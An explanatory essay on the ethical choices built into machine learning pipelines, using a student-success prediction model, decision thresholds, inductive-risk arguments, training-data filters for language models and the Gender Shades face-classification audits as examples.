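# Value-laden choices in machine learning: training data, optimisation targets and the limits of later correction

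## What is a machine learning pipeline, and where in it do people choose?

Machine learning is a family of methods by which a computer derives a rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Practitioners call the rule a model. Some models sort people by estimating who will repay a loan, who will fall ill again, or which family a social worker should visit. Others, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. Work on both kinds follows a sequence of steps called the pipeline: stating a problem, gathering data, picking a target (the recorded quantity that the model is to predict or maximise), training, testing and use. The divisions between steps are partly convention, and *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) divides the pipeline into four.

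People building a machine learning pipeline make choices that the evidence alone does not settle. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, argue that many of these choices, including some that look innocuous, require value judgements because different answers would favour different interests or ends. If they are right, the choices are ethical ones, whether or not the builders notice. People often add that nobody can repair the effects of such choices once the model exists. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, take a milder position, recommending ethical foresight early on, while designers still have latitude and before "path-dependencies" set in. Saying that early choices are easier to get right is a much weaker claim than saying that late corrections are useless, and it matters a good deal how far the evidence supports the stronger claim.

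### A university that predicts success

Fazelpour and Danks use a single example, a university that predicts "student success" from the records of past students to decide whom to support. Many institutions do something similar. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out an AI platform in autumn 2026 to identify struggling students among its roughly 46,000 active credit students. The most useful figures come from *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public college in Ontario that buys its prediction software. The researchers could not inspect the working system, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's own records. Their figures describe the replica, but most of the choices in it copy the college's.

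The earliest choice is whether to predict anything. A university may want to help its students, cut the cost of losing them, polish its reputation or attract government money. It could pursue any of these goals without a model, for instance by paying for tutors on the hardest first-year courses. Predicting which individuals are at risk leads naturally to helping individuals, and Fazelpour and Danks warn that goals for a whole group, such as diversity, can be overlooked. McConvey and colleagues cite critics who deny that the likelihood of dropping out reliably shows who needs help. They also report limited evidence that the help these systems trigger keeps students enrolled.

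### The training rule, symbol by symbol

Suppose the university goes ahead. Where past outcomes are on record, training (here "supervised learning") comes down to one instruction:

> choose the model *f*, from a family *F*, that minimises the sum over all *i* of *w*ᵢ × loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *i* indexes past students, *x*ᵢ is what the records hold about student *i* at the start, and *y*ᵢ is that student's outcome. The model turns *x*ᵢ into a prediction, the loss function penalises the gap between prediction and outcome, and the weight *w*ᵢ multiplies that penalty. People supply everything except the minimising, which a computer does.

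People first decide which students count as examples. The Ontario college provided 875,697 records, one per student per semester, covering 2008 to 2023. McConvey and colleagues kept only those from a student's first semester and dropped the ones with no known outcome, which left 168,550. The records don't include applicants the college rejected. The researchers used 46 features *x*, including school grades, English scores, campus, first language, part of the postal code, age and gender. They left out end-of-term results, which would surely have made the predictions more accurate, because the replica was meant to score students on arrival.

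The target *y* is an administrative definition, though it looks like a plain fact. At the Ontario college, success means completing the programme within the time allowed, so students who run out of money, fail or transfer to another institution all count as unsuccessful. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues studied similar predictions with American data in *Inside the Black Box* (2024). They explain in a Brookings article, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, that they counted as successful anyone who earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. A student who transfers and then graduates elsewhere could therefore be unsuccessful by the Ontario definition but successful by the American one. Fazelpour and Danks suggest other possible measures of success, including salary after graduation, the employer's prestige and the respect of fellow students.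 Each would identify different students for support.

Changing the loss function changes the model even when every record stays the same. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) includes an exercise comparing three losses, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that 70% of students with a certain set of features finish their course. Under squared error, where finishing counts as 1, not finishing counts as 0 and the penalty is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, the best prediction for all of them is 0.7. If the loss counts wrong verdicts, the best verdict is "will finish", which is wrong for 30 students in a hundred instead of 70. Now suppose that overlooking a student who will not finish counts five times as much as flagging one who will. The penalty per hundred students is then 30 × 5 = 150 points for "will finish" and 70 for "will not finish", so the model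 with the lowest loss flags the entire group. Someone chose the number five by judging how bad it is to leave a struggling student alone, compared with using up an adviser's time and telling a capable student that the college expects failure. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) includes the choice of loss function among the decisions that the public could help to make.

With equal weights *w*, a group affects the total in proportion to its size. The Ontario records put 154 students (0.09%) under "Unknown Gender", a category that combines non-binary students with those who declined to answer and those whose data are missing. A model could be wrong about all of them and the total would hardly change. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this problem for small groups generally. Builders can raise the weights of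 rare cases or use another method with much the same effect. McConvey and colleagues, for example, added synthetic records resembling those with the rarer outcome to the training data, which balanced finishers against non-finishers but did not balance the genders.

The remaining component is the family *F*, the set of candidate rules from which training picks one. A family of simple weighted sums will miss patterns that a family of branching rules can capture, and Birhane notes that the resulting errors may mostly affect some groups. The replica used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, with one model for domestic students and another for international ones. At the college itself, the purchased platform selected the type of model automatically, and staff could not change it.

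### From score to decision

A model can fit its training records by learning coincidences in them, so developers hold some data back to test it. McConvey and colleagues trained on 84,274 records, used 42,138 to turn the model's raw scores into trustworthy probabilities, and tested on another 42,138. Given one test student who finished and one who did not, the replica rated the non-finisher as the greater risk about 86% of the time, a respectable result for predictions made on the day of arrival. But the test records use the same definition of success as the training records. A good test result therefore shows that the model predicts the college's record of success, and testing on more data from the same source cannot show whether that record was worth predicting.

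The model produces a score, here the estimated chance of finishing, and someone has to set the threshold below which the college acts. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) notes that a fixed value of 0.5 is common. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds 0.5 well motivated if the two kinds of error do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified. If overlooking a struggling student is five times as bad as a needless flag, the college should flag whenever 5 × (1 − *p*) exceeds *p*, where *p* is the chance of finishing, which means flagging every student with a score under five sixths, or about 0.83. The replica's threshold was around 0.5 and flagged between 8% and 25% of students, depending on the group. McConvey and colleagues accept this as realistic because advisers can see only so many people,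 so the size of the advising staff partly determines the threshold, where a judgement about harm might have done so instead.

If a flag counts as the positive result, a needless flag is a false positive and a missed student is a false negative. (McConvey and colleagues call a prediction of success positive, so their tables use the two terms the other way round.) How often each error occurs in a group depends partly on its base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome in question. A struggling student is easier to miss in a group that mostly does well. The error rates McConvey and colleagues publish imply that about 66% of the domestic students in the test data finished, against 84% of the international students. The replica flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. Of those who did not finish, it missed 44% of the domestic students and 56% of the international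 ones.

The next stage is use, where the same score can help or harm the same people. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university that measures success by first-year grades, where minority students face extra obstacles in that year. Using the score to decide admissions would hurt those students, while using it to allocate support would help them. It also matters who receives the score. At Georgia State University, advisers could see a student's risk level but the student could not, according to Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*. Eleven institutions took part in a randomised trial of an advising programme that included such risk alerts. Georgia State's graduation rate rose by 7% after six years, and none of the other ten saw a significant gain. The programme also included degree planning and intensive advising, so the trial cannot isolate the score's effect.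 Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information outside the algorithm's data, such as money troubles.

Different people make these choices in different projects. Fazelpour and Danks observe that developers often pass the choice of success criteria back to the client who ordered the model. McConvey and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the vendor decides on features, outcome and optimisation, while the college sees little beyond the scores but has to answer for the results.

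### Language models

The training rule also applies to pretraining, the first stage of making a language model. Developers train the model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, so *x*ᵢ is a stretch of text and *y*ᵢ is the fragment that follows it. This requires no labelling, but someone still has to decide which writing to include.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and is not yet much good at answering questions. Post-training is the name for the later training that shapes how it answers, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* relates that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. One well-known part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) sets out in three stages. Developers first train the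 model further on text that people have annotated. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

> 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

where *r* is the reward model's score. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally the developers train the language model to raise its score, with a penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for drifting too far from where it started.

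So the target at this stage is a learned approximation of the judgement of the people who compared the answers. The developers choose those people, the prompts and the size of the penalty. They also choose whether to use one reward model or separate ones for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Two senses of "bias"

People who argue about these systems often use the word "bias", but they mean different things by it. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complain that some writers use it to describe and others to criticise. They prefer an older, neutral sense in which bias is a deviation from a standard. In the cases at issue here, the deviation is systematic. An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from the true value in the population, and a judgement is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. Danks and London quote figures in which women made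 up 7.8% of aerospace engineers, a clear departure from the population at large. Whether this is also a moral bias depends on how it came about and what the right standard is.

A model can have either statistical or moral bias without the other. If racism at a university holds minority students back, a model that faithfully reproduces the university's records will predict less success for them, making it statistically unbiased but morally biased. Danks and London also imagine the reverse, where developers of a model for allocating healthcare deliberately train it on figures that describe a fairer distribution than the real one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

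A report of bias therefore means little unless we know the standard behind it. Gándara and colleagues, using records of over 15,200 students, found that their models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black students and 21% of Latinx students, higher rates than for other students (*Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students*, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education). The standard there is equality of error rates between groups. The phrase "biased data" is just as unclear. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, object that it covers too many separate problems to help anyone find a remedy. The same confusion prolongs some public disputes. When critics attacked COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, its defenders replied that it was unbiased. Fazelpour and Danks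 point out that the defenders in such disputes almost always mean the statistical sense and the critics the moral one, and that both can be right.

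## In what sense is a technical choice an ethical one?

Many people would deny that a loss function or a threshold can be an ethical matter. Their view, here called the neutrality thesis, is that an algorithm is a piece of mathematics and cannot be blamed, so only its use is open to moral judgement. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought that programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought that programs would always reflect it.

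The neutrality thesis is partly true. Once people have fixed everything else in the training rule, the minimising is a calculation, and the moral views of whoever runs it do not affect the answer. But the builders also chose what to minimise. The thesis requires that choice to be mathematical too, which does not follow from the minimising being mathematical.

Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no interests to serve could not build a value-free algorithm for use on real people. This addresses the possible reply that a careful enough builder would settle all of those choices on technical grounds. Data often reflect an unjust society, and engineers often work under commercial pressure, but she does not rest her case on these facts because they leave open whether someone in a better position could be neutral. She takes her arguments from an older dispute about science.

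The target of that dispute is the value-free ideal, which lets moral and political values influence which questions scientists study, but not which answers they accept. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces it to philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated the discovery of an idea, where anything may play a part, from its justification, which they reserved for reason and evidence. The ideal still lets scientists prefer some theories to others that fit the evidence equally well. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed the qualities they look for as accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they are supposed to lead towards truth. The corresponding ideal in machine learning would let a university choose its problem for any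 reason, provided that its engineers then settled the design by epistemic values alone.

### How much evidence is enough?

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He thought the usual arguments feeble. Scientists do choose their problems and do have human weaknesses, but a defender of the ideal can call the choice of problem a preliminary to science and the weaknesses a lapse from it. His own argument concerns something that he took to be part of the job:

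1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

Rudner argues that scientists make ethical judgements as scientists. He compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Everyone would demand more evidence about the drug, because a mistake about it could kill someone. He also quotes a statistics textbook of the time, according to which the customary significance levels (5%, 1% and 0.3%) had no rigid theoretical basis.

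Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. In work published from 2000 onwards, Douglas extended the argument from the final conclusion to earlier steps, such as choosing a method and interpreting data. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, retell her example of a study testing whether an air pollutant is toxic. A false positive brings needless alarm and regulation, while a false negative leaves people breathing something harmful. With the same data, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the argument to machine learning, particularly to programs that estimate whether an offender will offend again. He argues that building them requires trade-offs that reflect values, and that the consequences can fall unequally on different people. In Johnson's simpler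 example, a program that detects human shapes correctly 75% of the time might be good enough to switch on the lights in an office, but it shouldn't control a car's brakes.

For a model that outputs probabilities, a short derivation makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that a person has the outcome in question. Let *c*_FP be the cost of a false positive (acting needlessly) and *c*_FN the cost of a false negative (wrongly holding back). Measure both costs against the correct decision, which then costs nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when

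> (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP < *p* × *c*_FN

Adding *p* × *c*_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

> act when *p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If a false alarm is nine times as bad, it is 0.9. For someone with a 20% chance of the outcome, the right decision is therefore to act if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and to hold back if the two are equally bad. (The university's threshold of five sixths, in the example above, follows from the same rule applied to the chance of finishing.)

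The rule also works in reverse, so anyone who uses a threshold *t* acts as if a missed case were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. But where staffing helps to set the threshold, as at the Ontario college, that ratio may not reflect a judgement anyone made.

The formula calculates a threshold from the costs of errors, but someone must first set those costs. They must also be on a common scale, which is hard when one error is a crime and the other is a person wrongly held in jail. A single threshold also assumes that a given error does the same harm whoever suffers it. Johnson cites the philosopher Clinton Castro's objection that American criminal justice already burdens Black people disproportionately, so a false alarm may do more harm to a Black defendant than to a white one. Anyone who accepts this and still wants one threshold for all must defend it on other ethical grounds,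 such as equal treatment.

### Could the expert report only a probability?

Critics of Rudner have mostly attacked his opening premise. Richard Jeffrey, replying in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956), denied that scientists need to accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they can assign probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who must act. This is attractive because one probability can serve many decisions in which mistakes have different consequences. A judge might use a COMPAS risk score to decide on bail or to choose who gets help in staying out of trouble, and no single threshold would suit both. Johnson notes that the maker's guide places the score at the first of five steps (assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation) and leaves the others to the practitioner.

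Rudner anticipated this objection. He wrote that to report a probability of *p* is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that the same argument applies to that hypothesis. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so the risk does not apply to it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed as it stood, and repairs it partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. That distinction seems the right basis for a reply, because whatever a scientist privately believes, giving a figure to a minister or a judge is an act, and someone has to decide that the figure is good enough to act on.

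Jeffrey's reply works better for machines than for people, up to a point. Training with squared error produces an estimate of a probability, like the 0.7 in the student example, without anyone having to say how much worse one error is than the other. The buyer can then apply its own threshold. Johnson allows that a computer may come closer than a human scientist to the ideal reasoner of probability theory, who revises every degree of belief exactly as the evidence requires. But she points out that the reply would still cover few of the machine learning programs in use, because most go on to classify people or things, often with nobody in between to weigh the consequences of errors. Even when a person makes the final decision, the program's output can influence it, and she cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings. Someone also has to choose which event the probability refers to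 and how that event is recorded.

Language models fit Jeffrey's division of labour even less well. A chatbot usually answers a question about a drug dose with a statement, not a probability to which the user could apply a threshold. Its developers face Rudner's problem about the drug, because they have to decide, through training or instructions, how reliable such an answer must be before the chatbot gives it instead of declining.

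### When several models fit the data

A second argument begins with underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of evidence is compatible with more than one general conclusion. Suppose that in a college's records every part-time student was over thirty, every full-time student was younger, and only the part-time students struggled. The rules "part-time students struggle" and "students over thirty struggle" both fit the records, but they give different predictions for a part-time student aged nineteen. The records don't show which rule is right, yet whether that student gets an adviser depends on which one is chosen.

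Every learning method needs assumptions that go beyond the data. A defender of the value-free ideal will say that epistemic values can supply them, such as a preference for simpler rules. Johnson replies with two arguments drawn from the philosopher Helen Longino. The first is that choosing one list of virtues over another needs justification. Longino proposed an alternative to Kuhn's list, based on feminist work on science, that includes novelty, attention to differences between the things under study, and usefulness for human needs. Consistency with accepted theories is a virtue if those theories are sound, but where they have helped to subordinate women, a scientist may have good reason to prize novelty instead. Johnson argues that if the choice between the lists rests on social considerations, the preferred list is not purely epistemic.

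The second argument is that an epistemic value can take on social content from its surroundings. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, research on impaired driving showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should. It was simpler to treat all bodies as alike, and researchers had a male body in mind.

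The case supports a narrower conclusion than Johnson draws. A uniform dose was a factual mistake, and better pharmacology would have corrected it without any politics. The social setting helps to explain why the simplification looked natural and why the error lasted so long. That is a useful warning for people who build models, since a simple model may work badly for people on whom nobody thought to test it. But the case does not show that a preference for simplicity is always a hidden social preference.

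Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, extend the argument from single models to the whole field. They ask why deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, displaced its rivals after 2012. The usual answer is ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the contest's best error rate from 25.8% to 16.4%. Yet neural networks from one Swiss group had won four computer vision contests in the preceding sixteen months with far less effect. ImageNet was unusual partly because of its size. Its 2010 edition had about 1.46 million images, while the older contest PASCAL VOC had fewer than 20,000. According to Dotan and Milli, researchers adopted both a new method and a new idea of a fair test, one with vast data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning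 best. Judging models this way favours large companies over those who cannot afford the hardware, and it counts against privacy and the environment.

Deep learning has since succeeded in fields such as logical reasoning, where Dotan and Milli considered it weak, so enthusiasts can point to much stronger performance than they could in 2012. This does not refute Dotan and Milli's argument, which is about what the word "performance" leaves out. But the values they describe enter through a method's side effects and the field's idea of progress, so one can accept their argument and still think that a particular network classifies photographs without favouring anybody.

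Dotan and Milli also suggest that accuracy itself may carry values, because of what it takes to achieve it. They quote guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission, under which an employer may not disfavour a protected group on the basis of data showing that its members are more likely to quit within five years. The example shows, more narrowly, that people sometimes rank another value above accuracy, which is enough to make "use whatever predicts best" a policy that needs an ethical defence.

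### Reasons that concern the truth

Sterkenburg gives the most careful reply in *Values in Machine Learning* (revised December 2025). He objects to the claim that machine learning is value-laden from beginning to end, though he does not defend the neutrality thesis. His reason is that any textbook justifies design choices on grounds that appear to concern truth. The data do leave a gap, but a belief about the subject can fill it. A chemist who sees one sample of a salt form a certain kind of crystal infers that other samples will do the same, relying on the principle that each substance has its characteristic form. Such principles may have no ultimate justification, as David Hume argued about all reasoning from past to future, but Sterkenburg observes that in that case moral values cannot provide one either.

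He finds the same pattern in a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American envelopes. They designed the network to look for the same local features, such as strokes, all over the image and to tolerate small shifts, because a 7 remains a 7 when it moves slightly to the left. The design uses this fact about handwriting to greatly narrow the family of candidate rules.

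Even simplicity can have a mathematical defence. Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits its training examples will also work on new ones. One of its central results concerns the method of picking, from a family *F*, the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Provided that *F* is simple enough in a precisely defined sense, and that there are enough examples, drawn independently from one source, the chosen rule will very probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in *F*. Here simplicity is a condition for a guarantee of accuracy, and the proof makes no mention of anyone's interests. (Many modern networks are far more complex than the theory recommends and work well anyway, for reasons that theorists do not yet fully understand.)

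The guarantee covers only the error rate over everyone together, and this limit matters for ethics. A rule can come close to the best possible average and still be wrong about most members of a small group, as with the 154 students under "Unknown Gender". We can have good epistemic reasons for wanting accuracy without having settled how much each person's case should count.

Sterkenburg himself finds that the pursuit of truth did not dictate many of the choices made in building the digit reader. LeCun and colleagues trained it to minimise squared error instead of the number of misread digits, because the training procedure needs a loss that changes smoothly. They also had to choose starting values for the network's parameters and a mathematical function for its units. Convenience played a part in such choices, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether it belongs with the ethical and social values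 that interest Johnson. He also sets aside inductive risk, though he acknowledges that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument that values are present. His criticism therefore weakens the argument from underdetermination but has little bearing on Rudner's argument from inductive risk.

### Sorting values, or disclosing them

If some values are unavoidable, people need a way to tell which are acceptable. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* surveys the proposals. The most direct is to name the values that builders should serve, such as fairness or accountability, but people in a plural society disagree about which values to name and how to rank them. Many engineers in effect allow any value that does not hurt measured performance, which ignores harms that nobody measures. Douglas focuses on the role a value plays, arguing that values may help decide how much evidence to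 demand but may not replace evidence. A university could lower its threshold to avoid missing a struggling student, but it could not delete records of failure to avoid embarrassment. Other proposals judge values by the standards that outsiders expect builders to follow, or by the social arrangements in which the work takes place.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* suggests testing all these proposals by whether they lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose, given the users, the methods and the setting. A diagnostic tool can be accurate in two countries and still fail in one of them because doctors there trust it too much. The test is sensible, but it assumes that the purpose is acceptable. If a college wants to improve its graduation figures by discouraging weak applicants, a model might serve that purpose well, and judging the purpose itself takes a moral argument that the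 test cannot provide.

A different approach is value transparency, in which builders tell the people who rely on a system which values it favours. They might disclose the values that guided them or the values the system is likely to promote in use, and the two can differ. Designers who chose a target because the data were cheap may honestly report no social aim, but the system may still disadvantage the poor. Disclosing likely effects is more useful to the public but much harder, because the builders have to foresee them. One program for classifying skin lesions learned that photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler. A statement of its designers' values would not have revealed this. Words such as "fairness" also mean different things to different readers. Even with disclosure, a college that learns of a value it dislikes can do little if the vendor alone controls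 the design.

### Strong and weak senses

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "value-laden" to mean different things. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between causes and reasons from the philosopher Z. B. Ward. In the causal sense, a choice is value-laden if someone's values helped to bring it about or if it affects something that people value. This is true of nearly every choice in a working system, so calling a choice value-laden in this sense is not very informative. The claim becomes interesting when it concerns the reasons for a choice, and it is strongest when nobody could justify the choice without appealing to a value.

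By that standard, deciding how much worse one kind of error is than another is value-laden in the strong sense. More data can help estimate how often a model will wrongly flag someone, but not how bad it is to be flagged. The same is true of giving up some accuracy to avoid using race, and of choosing between conflicting measures of fairness. The digit reader's starting values and the function for its units are at the weak end. Evidence does not determine these choices, but they ordinarily do not help or harm any group. Equally accurate models can still disagree about individual people.

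A component's place on this scale depends on its use. Squared error was a convenient choice for reading digits. In a model that predicts how much care a patient needs, it penalises an underestimate as much as an overestimate of the same size, and a doctor may strongly object to that.

Whether a technical choice is also an ethical one does not determine how hard it is to undo. The choice of decision threshold is about as clearly ethical as a technical choice can be, but if a model outputs probabilities, its users can change the threshold in a moment without retraining the model.

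## What is decided when training data are chosen?

A training algorithm learns only from the records that people give it. In the training rule set out earlier, a person missing from the data adds nothing to the sum, a fact that nobody wrote down is missing from *x*, and a prejudiced label counts as *y* just as much as an accurate one. Recent research on language models shows how such gaps arise when developers discard a great deal of text before training.

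### Which text a language model learns from

Developers usually start with a huge crawl of the web, which includes a lot of pornography, hate speech and repeated boilerplate. They remove unwanted pages with filters, programs that score or flag text before pretraining. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences that mention people's gender or origin. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender (non-transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The list flags text regardless of context, so it can remove sex education along with pornography.

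These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender people the filters remove. The difference came mainly from that one list. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions than of cisgender ones. Two linguistics students who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. But that figure comes from only two readers and a sample that deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

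Other filters select text for quality. In one popular design, a large language model rates web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a second model, small enough to run on billions of pages, is trained to reproduce the ratings. The three filters tested by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reward style as well as content. When an AI model rewrote 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, average scores rose on all three filters, and between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, went from a score of two or less to a pass.

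OpenAI used an earlier kind of filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter was trained to tell books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages, so "quality" meant resemblance to those sources. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point, and the characteristics of schools and their areas together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Reliable and unreliable news outlets received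 similar scores, so the filter was not measuring truth.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves, and also found that subject matter strongly affected which pages were removed. When set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a filter modelled on GPT-3's removed a third of those by home inspectors. One program for recognising English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mix languages. Two other results suggest that filters do not simply favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's economic output and the scores of its pages, and the filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than those of organisations.

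Filters for training data can also remove some dialects more often than others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Of 16 filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than the English associated with white Americans. They estimated that only 0.007% of documents in one widely used collection of training text contained it. Some of these documents were song lyrics or company posts imitating the dialect, which are a poor guide to how people talk. Filtering also did some good, since a word list had removed many texts that native speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable.

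A discarded page cannot affect pretraining. But all these studies measure what the filters remove, not how much the removal changes the finished model's answers or how much later training can make up for it.

### Mirroring a population or learning enough about each group

People who call a dataset unrepresentative may mean that its proportions differ from the population's, so that a group with 1% of the people doesn't have 1% of the records. Or they may mean that it has too few cases of some groups for the model to be equally reliable for every group, which can happen even when the proportions match exactly.

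Suppose researchers choose 10,000 people at random from a population in which 1% belong to a small group. They will get about 100 members of the group and 9,900 other people. Suppose also that 20% of each group has the outcome of interest. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

> √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of people. This comes to 4 percentage points for the small group and 0.4 for everyone else. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the researchers can expect a figure between 12% and 28% for the small group and between 19% and 21% for the others. To make the two equally precise, they need equal numbers, which means making the small group half of the sample. If they insist on keeping the proportions, they need 990,000 people to learn as much about the small group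 as they learned about everyone else from 10,000.

The Ontario college has the same problem. McConvey and colleagues used almost every student with a known outcome, so their data were about as representative of the intake as they could be. Yet the quarter of the records they kept for testing would contain only about 38 of the 154 students listed under "Unknown Gender". If the replica got 25% of those 38 wrong, its true error rate for such students could plausibly be between 11% and 39%.

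When a sample includes extra members of a small group, its simple averages no longer describe the population. Statisticians can correct for this with the weights *w*. In the half-and-half sample, each member of the small group would count as 0.02 of a person and everyone else as 1.98. The extra records remain useful for testing the model on the small group or for training a separate model for it. Whether to apply the weights during training is an ethical question, because weighted training aims at the best average result for the population, while unweighted training gives the two groups equal influence.

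### The Gender Shades study

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) studied programs that label a face as male or female, and showed what can happen when nobody checks the results for each group. In IJB-A, a US government set of test images, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin and only 22 were darker-skinned women. A program could have misclassified seven of those women, about a third, and still have scored 98.6% accuracy if it got everyone else right.

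Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. The set doesn't match any actual population, but it has enough people in each group to compare them. They tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, although one did best on darker-skinned men, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) points out.

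The cause of the gap is still disputed. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) repeats the common explanation that the training data were unbalanced and the usual tests inadequate. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested finished products from the outside, so the error rates they measured could not establish the cause. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of them IBM employees, examined mainly IBM's own program. When they digitally lightened the skin in photographs of 212 darker-skinned women, only five or nine of the women, depending on the method, went from misclassified to correctly classified. Cropping out the hair did not close the gap either in classifiers they trained for the purpose. Further analysis pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up, which the classifier treated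 as a sign of a female face.

This is good evidence that skin colour alone did not mislead the program, but it does not rule out the training data as a cause. A model trained on few images of African women has little chance to learn how their faces differ from men's, whatever the lighting. The IBM group trained one classifier on celebrity photographs, mostly of light-skinned people, and it correctly classified 70.5% of darker-skinned women and 86.8% of lighter-skinned women. But balanced numbers may not be enough. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) reports that the Pew Research Center trained several models on equal numbers of women and men, and every one was still more accurate for one gender than for the other.

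Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and the paper reports that their errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of these women. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that these results show the improvements were possible but do not prove that the audit caused them. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested how well programs find a face in a degraded image. It found a much smaller gap, with relative errors of 8.5% for lighter skin and 9.7% for darker skin, but the figures are not directly comparable because the task was different.

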